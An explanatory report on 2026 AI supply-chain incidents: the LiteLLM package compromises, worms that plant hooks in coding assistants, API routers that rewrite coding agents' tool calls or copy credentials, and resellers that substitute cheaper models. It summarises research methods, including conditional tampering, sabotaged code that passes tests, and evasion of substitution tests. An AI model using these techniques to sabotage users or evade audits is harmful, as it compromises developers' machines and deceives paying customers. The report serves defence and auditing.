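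A bug in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack. The malicious code started a new Python process, which triggered the same code and started another, until McMahon's computer ran out of memory. He traced the cause and published a warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that afternoon that hundreds of bots had then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and that someone using the project owner's account, probably an attacker, had closed it.

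### How long the bad versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked their installation. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25 UTC. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports about three hours. LiteLLM nevertheless advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC to check for infection.

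The 16:00 limit is a safety margin, since LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages by then. The other figures conflict. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. If that count starts at 10:39, the first report came at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. A quarantine at 11:25 would have come before the first report.

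PyPI's figure is probably right, because its staff handled the reports and have the records. The download counts also support it. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the 46 minutes it examined, while PyPI found more than 119,000 in total, so many of the downloads seem to have come after 11:25. Snyk's estimate of three hours is therefore rough but reasonable, and the 40 minutes that many later articles repeat is too short.

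The stolen data gives a better idea of the damage than download counts do, since one company's automated builds may fetch a package many times a day. In August 2026 Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack and linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) adds that another company, CloudSEK, found a similar number of organisations but stressed that it had measured exposure, not confirmed breaches. Many files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so some organisations may not know that they need to change their passwords.

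How much a victim lost depended on what the infected machine could reach. Comet, a company that makes tools for AI developers, searched more than 50 code repositories and found two automated workflows that had installed a poisoned version. Both held only test credentials, according to Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

### A pinned and an unpinned requirement

Developers list the packages their program needs in a file, and an installer such as pip chooses versions that satisfy the list. Suppose two projects each did a fresh install at 11:00 UTC on 24 March. The first project's file contained the line `litellm>=1.80`, which allows version 1.80 or anything newer, so pip installed the newest version it found, 1.82.8. The second project's file contained `litellm==1.80.0`, so pip installed exactly that version, as it would have the day before. Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact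 version or key in this way, so that it does not change unnoticed.

FutureSearch examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. The table gives an example of each kind of requirement FutureSearch found.

| Requirement | What pip would choose at 11:00 | Packages with this kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `litellm` | 1.82.8 | 283 |
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.82.8 | 1,388 |
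| `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 1.82.8 | 383 |
| `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | newest release before 1.82 | 74 |
| `litellm==1.80.0` | 1.80.0 | 209 |

About 88% of the packages therefore allowed a poisoned version. The true exposure was larger, because FutureSearch did not trace packages that depend on LiteLLM through other packages.

Pinning only the packages chosen directly doesn't solve this. If the developers of the programmer's assistant had pinned their agent framework, but the framework required `litellm>=1.80`, pip would still have fetched the newest LiteLLM. They would have needed a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the chain and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. The installer rejects any package whose hash doesn't match.

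A lock file protects the project that uses it, but not people who install that project as a library, because their installer uses the project's looser version requirements. Library developers have a good reason to keep these loose, since a program normally can't use two libraries that require different exact versions of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the proxy, was unaffected by the March attack because its developers had pinned its dependencies. A compromised image could have exposed the many keys a proxy can hold. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and people who installed from the source on GitHub were also unaffected. PyPI compared the downloads during the attack with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and estimated that 40–50% of all installations were unpinned.

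### The limits of pinning

Pinning a package to one version also keeps that version's flaws. After the attack, LiteLLM recommended pinning to a known safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier". LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed a SQL injection flaw in the part of the proxy that checks API keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malicious code but remained vulnerable to this flaw. Pins therefore need regular review, which is tedious for a program with forty packages and easy to put off.

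Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already compromised. A developer who created a lock file at 11:00 on 24 March could have locked in 1.82.8, and the fingerprint would have matched on every later check. Pinning to a version label on GitHub can also fail because the component's owner can move the label to different code, which is how TeamPCP could change 75 of Trivy's labels. PyPI advises pinning such components to the hash of a particular commit, a recorded state of the code, because nobody can change what that hash refers to.

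A cooldown makes the installer ignore every version published in, say, the last three days, which gives others time to find and remove a malicious one. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both bad LiteLLM versions. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates to developers, exempt those fixes by default.

Cooldowns depend on someone else examining the new version during the wait. In March, a person who had installed the package raised the alarm, and did so early because the attackers had made a programming error. If everyone had waited three days, the warning might have come later. Automatic scanning reduces this risk. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October 2026, several security companies noticed within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), although the package stayed on PyPI for nearly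 two hours.

### LiteLLM's repairs and the October attack

After March, LiteLLM divided its build pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. That separation would have stopped the attack early, because the infected Trivy would have found no publishing credentials to steal. Pinning Trivy to an earlier release by its hash would probably have stopped it too.

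LiteLLM also replaced its permanent PyPI credentials with Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI accepts releases from one named build workflow and gives it a short-lived token each time. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack. That seems right, provided LiteLLM had also deleted its old tokens, since the attackers would then have had to take over the workflow itself. Adopting the system required LiteLLM to move publishing to GitHub, because it ran its builds on CircleCI, which PyPI doesn't list as a supported platform.

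Signatures and checksums would have helped less. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images so that customers can check that an image comes from whoever holds LiteLLM's signing key, but the attackers in March did not tamper with the official images. LiteLLM also published checksums, which are hashes of files, for the older releases it had inspected, so that users can confirm that their copies are unaltered. Checksums do not help users detect a poisoned new release, because a package uploaded by an attacker also gets a valid checksum. Outside audits are another possible safeguard, but LiteLLM had already used Delve, an audit platform whose own work is in dispute.

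LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own repaired pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. The attacker started with the leaked master key that Wang traces. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains that the key gave access to an experimental platform for running agents. The platform used a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full rights, although the platform only needed to propose code changes. LiteLLM's staff had noticed in May that the key was public and had marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

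The attacker used the owner's token to obtain two engineers' tokens. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases normally required approval from an account tied to a particular laptop in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to send customers daily bug fixes. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. The pipeline took its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen.

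This time Docker users were exposed, because for about two and a half hours several labels, including the one for the latest version, pointed to an infected image. PyPI recorded roughly 49,000 downloads of the package. The malware looked for the login files of the coding assistants Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the provider keys in the proxy's database. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft to see which AI models they could be used to run.

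In November LiteLLM began signing releases using the build workflow's identity instead of a stored key, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. This is an improvement, but a hijacked workflow can still sign whatever it builds. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have helped far more, as would giving the agent platform a token that could only propose changes.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

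In its March campaign, TeamPCP used credentials stolen from one project to break into the next. A worm automates this. Once it runs on a developer's computer or a build server, it looks for credentials to publish packages and releases infected versions of the packages that developer maintains. People who install those versions spread it in the same way.

The worm called Mini Shai-Hulud first attacked packages related to the software company SAP in April 2026. Its largest wave, on 11 May, reached more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from the AI company Mistral. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). One of these packages has over 12 million downloads a week. SC Media (2026) puts the downloads of all the affected packages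 at more than 518 million, which measures their popularity, not the number of infections. The confirmed victims include two OpenAI employees, from whose devices the worm stole a limited amount of credential material.

The worm spread despite short-lived publishing tokens because it took over projects' build workflows on GitHub and obtained valid tokens there, according to *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026). LiteLLM avoided infection because it calls Mistral's models directly over the internet and had never installed Mistral's package.

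TeamPCP then published the worm's code, and a close relative called Miasma appeared on 1 June. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, describes how an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add steps to the company's build workflows. Thirty-two packages containing malicious code went out with provenance attestations, which are signed records of the pipeline that built a package. The attestations were valid and accurate because Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages. Two days later, a variant infected 57 more packages in under two hours, including the official package for Vapi, a platform for voice applications. Hartman is unsure whether TeamPCP was behind these attacks, since anyone could now use the code.

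Red Hat found no infected packages in its own products and closed the incident on 17 June (Red Hat, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages*, 2026). A week later an attacker used another developer's account to publish more than 20 infected versions in less than three seconds (ThaiCERT, *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*, 2026), too fast for a human reviewer to step in before the last one.

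Both worms also used coding assistants. The configuration files of an assistant such as Claude Code can contain hooks, which are commands that the assistant's software runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Mini Shai-Hulud added hooks to Claude Code and to the code editor VS Code to survive a restart. Removing the infected package may leave the hooks in place, so a developer who only checks the list of installed packages may believe the machine is clean.

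Miasma also spread through code repositories. OffSeq's *73 Microsoft GitHub repositories impacted by Miasma malware* reports that it could run when a developer opened an infected repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, and that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in response. Lock files and cooldowns don't protect against this, because the developer doesn't install a package. Training the model to refuse suspicious instructions wouldn't help either, because the assistant's software runs a hook without going through the model. The programmer would have to read the configuration files in a stranger's project before opening it in her assistant, or open it on a machine that holds none of her credentials.

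## API routers that alter an agent's tool calls

Outsiders attacked LiteLLM, but the operators of some other routers attack their own users. These operators don't have to break in, because users send them requests and let their agents carry out whatever comes back.

### Why people use routers

With a router, the freelance programmer needs only one key and pays one bill. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks her key on each request, picks one of its accounts with model providers, and forwards the request under that account. Like LiteLLM, a router can fall back to another provider. It can also spread requests over several accounts or look for the lowest price. OpenRouter, one of the best-known routers, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu, Li and colleagues in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*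 (2026).

Other users choose routers for lower prices, convenient payment or access to models that providers don't offer in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In China, where people face restrictions on using OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs directly, a large resale market has grown on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu, according to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026). Thousands of sellers run routers built from the same few open-source templates, and some have had more than 30,000 repeat purchases. The sellers are anonymous, so a cheated customer has nobody to hold responsible.

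### Why encryption doesn't help

The programmer's laptop connects to the router over TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses. The router has a separate TLS connection to the model provider. TLS stops eavesdroppers on the network from reading either connection, but the router can read both because it is one end of each. It decrypts her request, reads it and encrypts it again for the provider, then does the same with the reply.

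In an ordinary man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker has to forge a certificate or trick the victim's computer into connecting to the wrong server. Here the programmer entered the router's address in her assistant's settings herself, and the certificate correctly shows that she has reached the router.

A router needs some of this access to do its job. It has to read the model's name to know where to send the request, and it often converts messages between providers' formats. But it also sees the prompts, the files the agent has opened, any passwords in those files, and the tool calls. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) compares routers with MCP servers. A malicious MCP server can forge the results of its own tools, whereas a router sees every tool call and the whole conversation around it.

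Routers also buy access from one another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a developer buys access from a Taobao seller, who gets keys from a larger reseller. The reseller sends the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that runs the model. Each of these can read and change everything that passes through it. The developer configured only the first and can't see the rest, and if one of them alters a message, the others can't tell.

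### The part of the reply that nobody checks

A model's reply to an agent has two parts and can be written as

r = (x, c),

where x is the text that a person might read and c is the part that the agent executes, meaning the choice of tool and its arguments. If the programmer asks her assistant to fix a bug, x might be "I'll run the tests first" and c the command that runs them.

The router receives a tool call c from the provider and delivers c′ to the agent, which carries out c′. If the router is honest, c′ does the same thing as c. The agent can't confirm this, because the provider attaches nothing to c that would prove the model produced it. The agent's software can check only that c′ is well formed, for example that the tool exists and the arguments have the right types, and a malicious command can pass that check. The lack of a verifiable link between the model's output and the agent's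 action is called the response-path integrity gap.

Router attacks differ from prompt injection because the router changes the tool call after the model has produced it. A hostile sentence on a web page works only if the model follows it, and developers train models not to. Even a model that never followed an injected instruction would give no protection against a router that alters its tool calls.

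Liu and colleagues divide the attacks into two main classes. In the first, the router alters the tool call. It may change the address from which a command downloads an installer, or replace a package name with a similar one that the attacker has registered. The package swap is harder to filter because the command still fetches from the usual registry. In the second class, the router changes nothing but copies any keys or passwords that pass through, so the user sees normal traffic and results. A provider's signature on its tool calls could expose an altered call, but it wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets.

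### Testing 428 routers

To measure how often routers do this, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account at each router and connected a sandboxed coding agent to it. The agent's tasks, some of them from the public test set TerminalBench 2.0, required it to run commands, install packages and change files.

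The agent executed every tool call it received, while monitoring software looked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent then classified each suspicious run as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic: AWS access keys and the private key to a wallet holding a little Ethereum.

| Finding | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
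|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS key after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the eight free routers that rewrote calls did so only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample. For the same reason, a user who tries a router for an afternoon and sees nothing wrong has learned little about it.

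The credential figures are weaker evidence against particular operators. The researchers counted a router if somebody used a planted AWS key after it had passed through that router. But the router may have forwarded the request to others, and *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any router in the chain could have leaked the key. The same doubt applies to the wallet, which held less than $50.

The sample is also far from representative. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones, and the researchers did not test enterprise or invitation-only services. *The Cost of Proxies* calls this a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. The overall rate of 2.1% therefore can't be applied to OpenRouter or a company's own gateway.

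The figures also don't show whether paying makes a router safer. The rate was 3.6% for paid routers (one in 28) and 2% for free ones (eight in 400), but the paid group is small. Even if the researchers had picked those 28 at random, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

Wu and colleagues later examined 3,332 replies from 20 routers in a different part of the market and confirmed no cases of injected code. For most of the 20, they required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded most of the services in the earlier sample. The two results are compatible, because if 2.1% of routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such router about 65% of the time.

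The tests differed too. Wu and colleagues sent separate requests about code and software setup and did not execute the returned tool calls. These requests would not have triggered a router that acts only when it detects a long session, a useful password or an unattended agent. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against pooling their rate with that of Liu and colleagues.

The one problem the researchers found with tool calls was that four routers returned them even though the request had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The cause could be malice, but a fault in converting requests between formats seems at least as likely. In either case, an agent shouldn't rely on the router to enforce such a restriction.

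### Leaked keys and weak passwords

A router can put its users at risk even if its operator intends no harm. Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies to find out how.

In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, which would cost a substantial amount at OpenAI's prices. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, and the researchers could see several credentials in at least one of them.

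The researchers can't always tell who used the key. It could have been a router operator, someone further along a chain of routers, or someone with no router. But if a router serves its customers with a leaked key, whoever controls that key may be able to read the customers' traffic. An operator who uses a leaked key isn't being honest with OpenAI, but may not intend to harm their customers.

For the second study, the researchers set up routers with known flaws or weak passwords. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the routers used 20 domains and 20 internet addresses, and received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these attempts were probably automated scans, which any badly protected server attracts.

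Outsiders then began sending real users' requests through the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens. The researchers could have read 13 gigabytes of prompts and replies. These came from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines and contained 99 different credentials. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers, but a criminal in the same position could have kept everything and also altered the commands.

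The users behind these sessions had presumably never heard of the decoys. They had configured some other router, and someone behind it was sending their requests to the decoys because they were cheap. An honest first router therefore doesn't protect users if it forwards their requests to a badly protected one.

In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent was running with automatic approval, which coding tools often call "YOLO mode", so it executed each command without asking. A router could have run its own commands on those users' machines without disguising or delaying them. These were people whose requests ended up at a hijacked router, and they may be keener on cheap, unattended work than most, so the share among all Codex users could be quite different.

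Organisations that host their own router avoid the anonymous sellers, but they still have to secure it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM that its developers fixed in August 2026. Anyone with a valid account on a company's LiteLLM proxy could make it send a request containing the company's key for the model provider to a server of their choice. LiteLLM had a list of settings that users could not change, but the list was incomplete. A junior employee or a contractor with limited access could have obtained the key to which everyone's use was billed.

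### How altered code can pass its tests

The 428-router study shows that some operators tamper with tool calls. In May 2026 another research team studied how much damage such tampering could do before a developer noticed. The team ran its own copy of new-api, a popular open-source router, so no outside users were involved. It estimated that roughly 88% of mainstream agents let users supply their own key and send their traffic through a router. The estimate doesn't show how many people use these agents with a router.

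In this attack, the router waits for the model's genuine reply and changes one field in the executable part. It then uses the victim's own key to ask the same model to rewrite the rest of the reply so that the explanation fits the changed action. The new text has the expected style because it comes from the expected model. A statistical test that compares replies with genuine samples flagged only 54% of the altered runs. The extra request roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn, and a user who watches the bill closely might notice.

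One experiment asked an agent to fix real bugs in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The bug reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set for coding agents. Django's public tests checked each fix, and a separate security check, hidden from the developer, looked for a weakness that the router had tried to add.

The code failed the security check in 69.0% of the attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of normal runs. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of the attacked runs, compared with about 60% of normal runs. Code that passed the tests but failed the security check would fool a developer. The exact share of attacked runs that produced such code isn't clear from these figures, but it must lie between about 21% and 52%. The sample was small, at about 60 runs, and included only the 12 of 18 bugs for which the team could reliably construct a harmful edit.

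On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. As a share of all tasks, including those where the agent submitted nothing, the figure is 72.6%. The attack lowered the pass rate only slightly, from 65.4% of normal runs to 62.4% of attacked ones.

Tests miss this sort of change because they check only behaviour that somebody thought to test. In one of the Django cases, the bug concerned how a web page joins the items of a list. Websites must escape text from visitors, which means converting special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them as code. The model's fix was correct and did not change a nearby function that escapes text. The router changed one line so that this function marked the text as safe without escaping it. All the tests passed, and Claude Code reported a verified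 fix, but a visitor to a site using the altered code could store a script that would run in other visitors' browsers.

The team considers the changed code indistinguishable from honest code in an ordinary review. I think this is slightly overstated, since a reviewer who knew Django might well ask why a fix for joining lists had changed the escaping function. But people often use coding agents so that they don't have to read every line, and they commonly stop reading once a test passes.

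The team also tested the attack on tasks other than programming, using Agent Security Bench (ASB), which simulates agents in ten professional roles and measures how often an attacker can make them take an action the user didn't request. The router attack succeeded in 89.1% of cases, averaged over five models, and direct prompt injection in 42.6%. The router attack's success rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5.

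The comparison shows that resistance to prompt injection doesn't carry over to router attacks. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection has to convince the model, while a router attack requires control of a router. Newer models have replaced most of the five since May. Better training could lower the figure for prompt injection, but it would do little to stop a router from altering a reply the model has already sent.

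### Whether coding agents stop an altered call

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and connected it to Claude Code, Codex and two other agent programs. None of the four checked whether a reply was genuine. Nearly all the altered calls arrived in a format the programs accepted, but the researchers did not measure how many the programs would have executed.

Fu and colleagues studied this question in July 2026 with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They recorded an agent working normally on a real bug, then replayed the model's replies with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. Because the replies were otherwise the same, differences between the runs were more likely to come from the inserted call than from the model's usual variation.

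The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, divided equally among running hostile code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and adding bad packages. They tested each configuration with all 400 calls in each of three bug-fixing tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs. They also disguised the calls at four levels. At the crudest level, the router replaced the whole reply with the malicious call. At the next, it kept the genuine reply and added the call at the end. The two subtler levels also changed the text so that the call looked like a natural part of the work.

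The agents blocked none of the calls at any level. The first experiment used settings that approve every action, such as Claude Code's "bypassPermissions", which makes its result less surprising. The agents also blocked nothing under stricter settings, which is more informative.

Claude Code's plan mode is meant to let the agent read files and propose changes without making any. Fu and colleagues found that it enforced this restriction only through instructions to the model. The router added its call after the model had responded, so the software executed the call even if the model had followed the instructions. Some other settings use a model to review risky actions, but the agent sent the review requests through the same router, which could tamper with the answers. When the researchers sent the requests directly to a model provider instead, the reviewing models caught some of the malicious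 calls but missed many.

Plan mode looks fixable, because the agent's software could refuse any call that writes a file or runs a command while the mode is on, whatever the model or the router sends. This wouldn't help once the user leaves plan mode and lets the agent start work.

The user would often have little reason to suspect anything. Fu and colleagues compared how often Claude Code fixed the bugs with and without the crudest attack, using four models. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. The agent usually kept working on the bug after running the attacker's command. Three tasks are too few to show how large the drop would be in general, and the researchers ran each combination of task and malicious call only once.

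Fu and colleagues did not measure how much human approval would help. They excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which the user approves actions one by one, because they wanted to measure the software without human decisions. In one run, the agent was correcting a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries, when the router made it download and run a script from an unrelated address. A programmer who had to approve that command might well have refused. She would be less likely to object to a one-line edit in a file that the agent was already changing, especially after approving many harmless edits.

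## Whether the model that answers is the model requested

Model substitution means serving one model under another's name. A router that leaves every tool call intact can still cheat its users this way, by sending their requests to a cheaper model than the one they pay for. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), substitution can be intentional or accidental, and the substitute may be a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model.

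Each reply includes a field with the model's name, but the router fills in that field and can copy the name from the programmer's request. Asking the model what it is isn't reliable either, because the router can add a hidden instruction to give a particular name.

### Testing a router from outside

The simplest test is to ask the router and the official API the same questions and compare the scores. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* with three services that resell access to models in regions the official APIs don't serve. They had found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each reseller.

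A gap that large shows that customers weren't getting the official service, but not why. Zhang and colleagues also used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that compares a service's replies to fixed questions with stored profiles of known models. It identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, so the model may have been genuine, with its scores lowered by changed settings or hidden instructions.

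Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that a reseller is providing the model requested. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the genuine GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a buyer who compared only those scores would not have noticed a difference. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3%.

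Across the three resellers, the fingerprint failed to match the advertised model in 11 of 24 cases (46%). Four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply those. In Zhang and colleagues' own controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, but Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16. They had an interest in that result because they were comparing LLMmap with their own method, but the 46% is at best a rough figure.

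Another approach is to compare output distributions. A model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random, so a large sample of its replies has a statistical pattern that other models don't quite reproduce. If the model's weights are public, a buyer can run it locally and calculate how surprising each reply from the router would be. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of this kind. The surprise s_t of the token at position t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. H_t is the average surprise to expect at that position, and σ_t² is the variance. The whole reply gets the score

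z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

A genuine reply usually scores near 0 and rarely above 3. The buyer counts the replies above 3 in a batch of, say, 200 and checks whether the count is higher than it is for honest services.

Honest services complicate this because they may run the same model at a different temperature (a setting for how random the output is), penalise repeated words or add standing instructions, usually without documenting it. These choices shift the scores of the whole batch, whereas using another model for some of the requests produces a few replies that stand out. The buyer therefore first finds the temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero, then counts the outliers.

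With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test detected a substitute model answering 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate stayed below 7% at all 26 honest services. Two older tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing in the settings where the researchers compared them. The new test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it detected the substitution only 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. It also can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because their weights are secret.

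A buyer can also test secret models with questions near the edge of their knowledge, since this requires only the official API. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. On some facts in between, such as little-known numbers, a model gives the same answer each time, sometimes the same wrong one, while other models often give a different answer. When Fang and colleagues repeated such questions, four models matched their own earlier answers 84–93% of the time, and other models matched those answers 44–79%.

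The buyer counts a router's mismatches and checks whether the official model's own inconsistency could explain them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, contradicted itself on about three of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, and the test uses that higher figure to avoid failing routers that serve the requested model. A router with 5.4% mismatches passed, while one with 13.4% failed.

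The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model cheaper than the claimed one or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials of genuine models. Once the buyer has a set of questions, one check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. On six real platforms, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of the 28 models on offer, six of them Claude models. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution.

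Partial substitution is harder to detect this way. Even with two rounds of questions, the method reached 95% detection only when a cheap substitute answered 15–34% of requests, depending on the models involved. For substitutes of the same class, the range was 22–55%.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest seller could also spot specially constructed test prompts and send only those to the real model. Questions about obscure facts are harder to spot, though not impossible, because they look more like ordinary use and the buyer can generate new ones. A seller can also cheaply train a weaker model to imitate the real one and pass identity checks, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*.

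### Twenty routers selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues used edge questions to test 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They found candidates by asking four chatbots for recommendations, searching the web and reading community lists. They kept services that an individual could join with a deposit of $15 or less. Ten routers charged at least 5% less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more. They enlarged the sample after seeing the results of a pilot with four cheap routers, so neither price group is a random sample.

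For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They sent each router each question five times and compared the number of correct answers with the official API's. To find out how much substitution this comparison would detect, they also mixed saved answers from official and cheaper models in known proportions and ran the comparison 1,000 times per mixture. The table shows how often the comparison flagged each mixture.

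| Claimed model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A router could therefore send a quarter of its Astra requests to the cheaper Luna with little risk of a flag. Luna's knowledge is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events don't distinguish the two. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers selected the questions using answers from the same substitutes.

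The comparison flagged seven of the ten cheap routers and two of the other ten for at least one model. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result suggests a link between price and quality but doesn't establish one. Fang and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the low-priced version on five and the higher-priced version on one.

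The flagged gaps vary widely. One cheap router answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. Another was flagged for scoring 5.6 percentage points below the official API on Astra. A third, which charged the official price, was no longer flagged when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. The flags don't show which model answered, since a hidden instruction or a different setting could also lower the scores.

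Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 pairs of router and model. Nine pairs had a flag both times, 19 had none either time, five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five lost flags had rested on gaps of less than nine points, so chance may explain those three flags. The researchers did not retest the official API against itself in the same way, so the normal rate of such changes is unknown.

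The change looks more substantial for one router that charged the official price. It matched official Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. Some of its replies said that nobody had won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature yet, while others answered the same question correctly. This would fit the router sending some of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested it only once, in early October, would have found nothing wrong.

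### Disabled tools, missing injections and extra tokens

Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls in response to requests that had switched tools off, and 24 of those calls came from one router. Every call was for a dummy tool that did nothing. The official APIs returned no tool calls to such requests.

Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injections in 3,332 replies, and Liu and colleagues found nine tampering routers. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams tested different sellers with different work. If the replies were independent, Wu and colleagues' result would put the rate of confirmed injections in similar single requests below 0.09% with 95% confidence, but it gives no such limit for long agent sessions.

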